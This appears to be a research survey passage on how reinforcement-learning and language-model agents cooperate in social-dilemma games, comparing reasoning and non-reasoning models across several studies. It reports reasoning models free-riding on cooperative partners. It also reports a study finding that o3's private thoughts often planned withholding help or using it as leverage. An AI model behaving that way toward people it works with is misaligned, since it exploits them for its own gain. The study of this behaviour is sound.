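In tests with copies, where a single agent filled every role, some agents that had done well in training and among strangers did badly in a game about running chemical reactions. Some of them had specialised and relied on others to do the rest, so their apparent cooperation was a division of labour that no agent could reproduce with copies of itself.

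McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, had already explored a possible remedy for narrow training. They gave agents preferences about how rewards are distributed within a group, and compared populations with varied preferences to populations with similar ones. In two games that mix common and conflicting interests, the results suggested that agents from varied populations learned more general, better-performing policies. This fits the experiments by Baker and by Weis and colleagues, where agents learned to respond to their partners only if training included varied behaviour. However, agents with more general policies aren't necessarily kinder, since meeting many kinds of partner may simply teach an agent to get the most out of each, as a planner would.

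### Language-model agents in new scenarios

A second version of Melting Pot followed in 2022, and the suite became the basis of a contest. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on a successor contest for language-model agents, held in 2024, in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a simulator in which agents say what they want to do in ordinary language and a game master decides what happens.

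Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as memory, prompts and calculations. They could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 unseen ones. The agents haggled over fruit, chose pubs with friends who preferred different ones, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played social dilemmas on a reality show. As in Melting Pot, the agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority among unfamiliar players.

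The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. The name should not be taken to mean that the baseline works out the best strategy, since Smith and colleagues report results from only one small model. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered an agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

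Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, as one would expect if teams had tuned their agents to those scenarios. The prosocial agents in Melting Pot had adapted to cooperative partners in much the same way. But the model also sometimes lost track of its goals or produced meaningless output, so a low score may reflect incompetence. High scores are ambiguous too, because most scenarios rewarded an agent only if it found gains for both sides, and a competent self-interested planner would also look for those.

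### Lower cooperation in reasoning models

Neither evaluation shows what a planner would do in the agents' place. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, agents with and without planning reached the same outcome, but planning only slightly affected their choices. The closest available comparison is with reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. If deliberation makes a model something like a planner, these models should show how planners behave.

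*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in six games, with 100 trials for each model and game. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to its partner, who receives double. In the public goods game, four players either keep 100 points or put them into a pot that is doubled and split equally. In the dictator game, the model decides how much of 100 points to give away. Each game is played once. The table gives the results without and with reasoning.

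| Models | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Contributed, public goods | Share given, dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

The figures fall in every case, but by very different amounts. A one-shot maximiser of its own points would keep everything in all three games. Most of the reasoning models moved a long way towards that behaviour, while Claude hardly moved in two of the games.

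Self-interested planning explains the models' punishments less well. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the first two games. But in another game, where one player took points from a second, it gave up 6 of its own points in all 100 trials to remove 30 from the offender. A planner that maximized only its own points and expected no further encounters would have kept the 6 points.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a fund, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. The copies also chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Four conventional models contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 for o1-mini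 to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort.

With all seven agents in one group, a contribution of 20 tokens returns about 4.6 to the contributor, a net loss of 15.4. An agent maximising its payoff from a single round would contribute nothing unless it expected to be punished. Each punishment token costs its target 3, so one from each of the other six members would cost a free-rider 18, making it better to contribute. The language models mostly chose rewards over punishments, so free-riders had less reason to expect punishment than in the human experiments on which the game was based.

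Neither study told the models to maximise their own income, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal. A model that gives its points away is therefore not making a mistake, and one that keeps them has adopted a goal that the prompt doesn't contain. For example, Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to reason in five steps. In one trial, the reasoning supplied the selfish aim as well as the means of pursuing it, since the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

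### The same model with more reasoning

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than how much they deliberate. Li and Shirado assume that the two models in each pair share much of their training because they were released close together, but close release dates are weak evidence of shared training. Reasoning models go through additional training, and their developers may also have changed the training that shapes how a model treats other people. Comparing one model with itself at different levels of reasoning avoids most of this problem.

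Such comparisons exist for five models. Two come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models in 38 games. The cooperation rates in the table come from different games, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Model | Game | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Public goods, played once | 96% | 33% |
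| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Public goods, played once | 99% | 93% |
| o3-mini | Public goods, 15 rounds | 46% of tokens | 63% of tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Repeated cooperation games | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Repeated cooperation games | 39–40% | 39–40% |

GPT-4o's cooperation collapsed when the model had to write out its reasoning and fell by more than half when it had to reconsider its first answer, so deliberation can reduce cooperation without any change in training. But deliberation made little difference to three of the other models, and o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, contrary to the title of the study that reports this result.

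The o3-mini result is tentative because there was only one run at the highest reasoning effort. At low effort, almost every contribution was between 5 and 15 tokens. At high effort, 66% were 15 or more and 30% were 5 or less, a split that the average doesn't show. More reasoning seems to have produced more decisive choices, both to contribute a lot and to contribute little.

Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or ability to reason did. Rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that range may come from the study's design, since the nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, while the other 16 also played each other. Even so, reasoning models don't all behave alike. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), a study of collaboration in which agents lose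 nothing by helping, 39.3% of the private thoughts of OpenAI's o3 contained explicit reasoning about withholding help or using it as leverage. The figure was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering.

### Repeated games, where planners can cooperate

Low cooperation in a one-shot game would be weak evidence about planners in general, even if deliberation did make models behave more like planners. Suppose Li and Shirado's public goods game is repeated, and each player contributes until someone fails to. A player earns 200 points a round while everyone contributes, 250 in the round when it alone defects, and 100 in each round afterwards. By the formula for the far-sighted maximiser, contributing is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least (250 − 200)/(250 − 100), or 1/3.

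Li and Shirado did run this game for ten rounds. Groups of four o1 agents contributed only about 20% of the time, while groups of four GPT-4o agents contributed almost always. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but each additional o1 agent lowered the group's earnings. The prompt said only that future interactions were uncertain, so the models did not know in advance that the game would repeat. o1's behaviour looks like short-sighted selfishness, but a far-sighted planner that thought another round unlikely would also have started by keeping its points, though it should have revised that belief after several rounds.

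More recent models do cooperate in repeated games. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Some partners used an extortion strategy, while others used a generous one that always returned cooperation and often forgave defection. Three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Their overall cooperation rates were no lower than those of older models without reasoning. The rate rose from 43% for GPT-4o to 54% for GPT-5.2 and stayed at 57% for Claude.

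Even in a version of the game where cooperating was always better for the player itself, the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the reasoning models always cooperated. Some of the older models' apparent lack of cooperation may therefore be a failure to understand the payoffs.

These results still don't isolate the effect of deliberation. De Melo and colleagues point out that the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, training data and safety training. They also asked the reasoning models to explain every choice, but had not asked this of the older models in the main runs.

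Because the partners' strategies were fixed, the models' choices can be compared with those of a player that maximises its total score. Against a generous partner, such a player would cooperate until near the end and defect in the last round, when the partner can no longer respond. GPT-5.2 did this every time. Claude kept cooperating through the last round, giving up 2 points. Gemini 3 always cooperated at the end if its partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, its choice depended partly on the expression on the partner's simulated face.

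The same planner would also cooperate with a scripted extortioner, but all three models mostly refused to, so they earned less than they could have. One of Claude's explanations was that defecting would give the partner a reason to return to cooperation, though a script cannot act on such a reason.

Affonso's ten-round games showed the same differences in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Affonso suggests that cooperation has become a goal in itself for the Claude models, but concedes that they may not work backwards from the end of the game. In either case, the models would not be maximising their own points, and selection among agents did not cause this.

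GPT-5 Nano defected almost from the start, even after its partner had cooperated. Two planners certain of each other's reasoning would also defect in a game of known length, but a planner that might be facing Tit for Tat would have good reason to try cooperating. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in these games (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1), constant defection earns 14 points against Tit for Tat over ten rounds, while cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 32.

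What a model reasons about may matter more than how much it reasons. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven openly available models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They told the agents that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another and that their aim was long-term reward, and they varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In ten of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at 95% or above regardless of how many rounds were visible. In the other 18, it declined as agents saw more rounds. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92% of its prisoner's dilemma moves when it saw two past rounds and in 21% when it saw 80.

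A longer record should not make a planner do worse, because it could ignore the older rounds. The models' written reasoning suggests why they did worse. They wrote more about future benefits when cooperation lasted, and more about past defections and risk when it broke down. Removing the written reasoning often reduced the decline, so deliberation was making some agents less cooperative in a game where a far-sighted maximiser could have sustained cooperation.

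Liu and colleagues then trained one of the affected models, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, including three that were not in the training examples. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the move that followed, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to look ahead, or it may have learned to cooperate and give forward-looking reasons.
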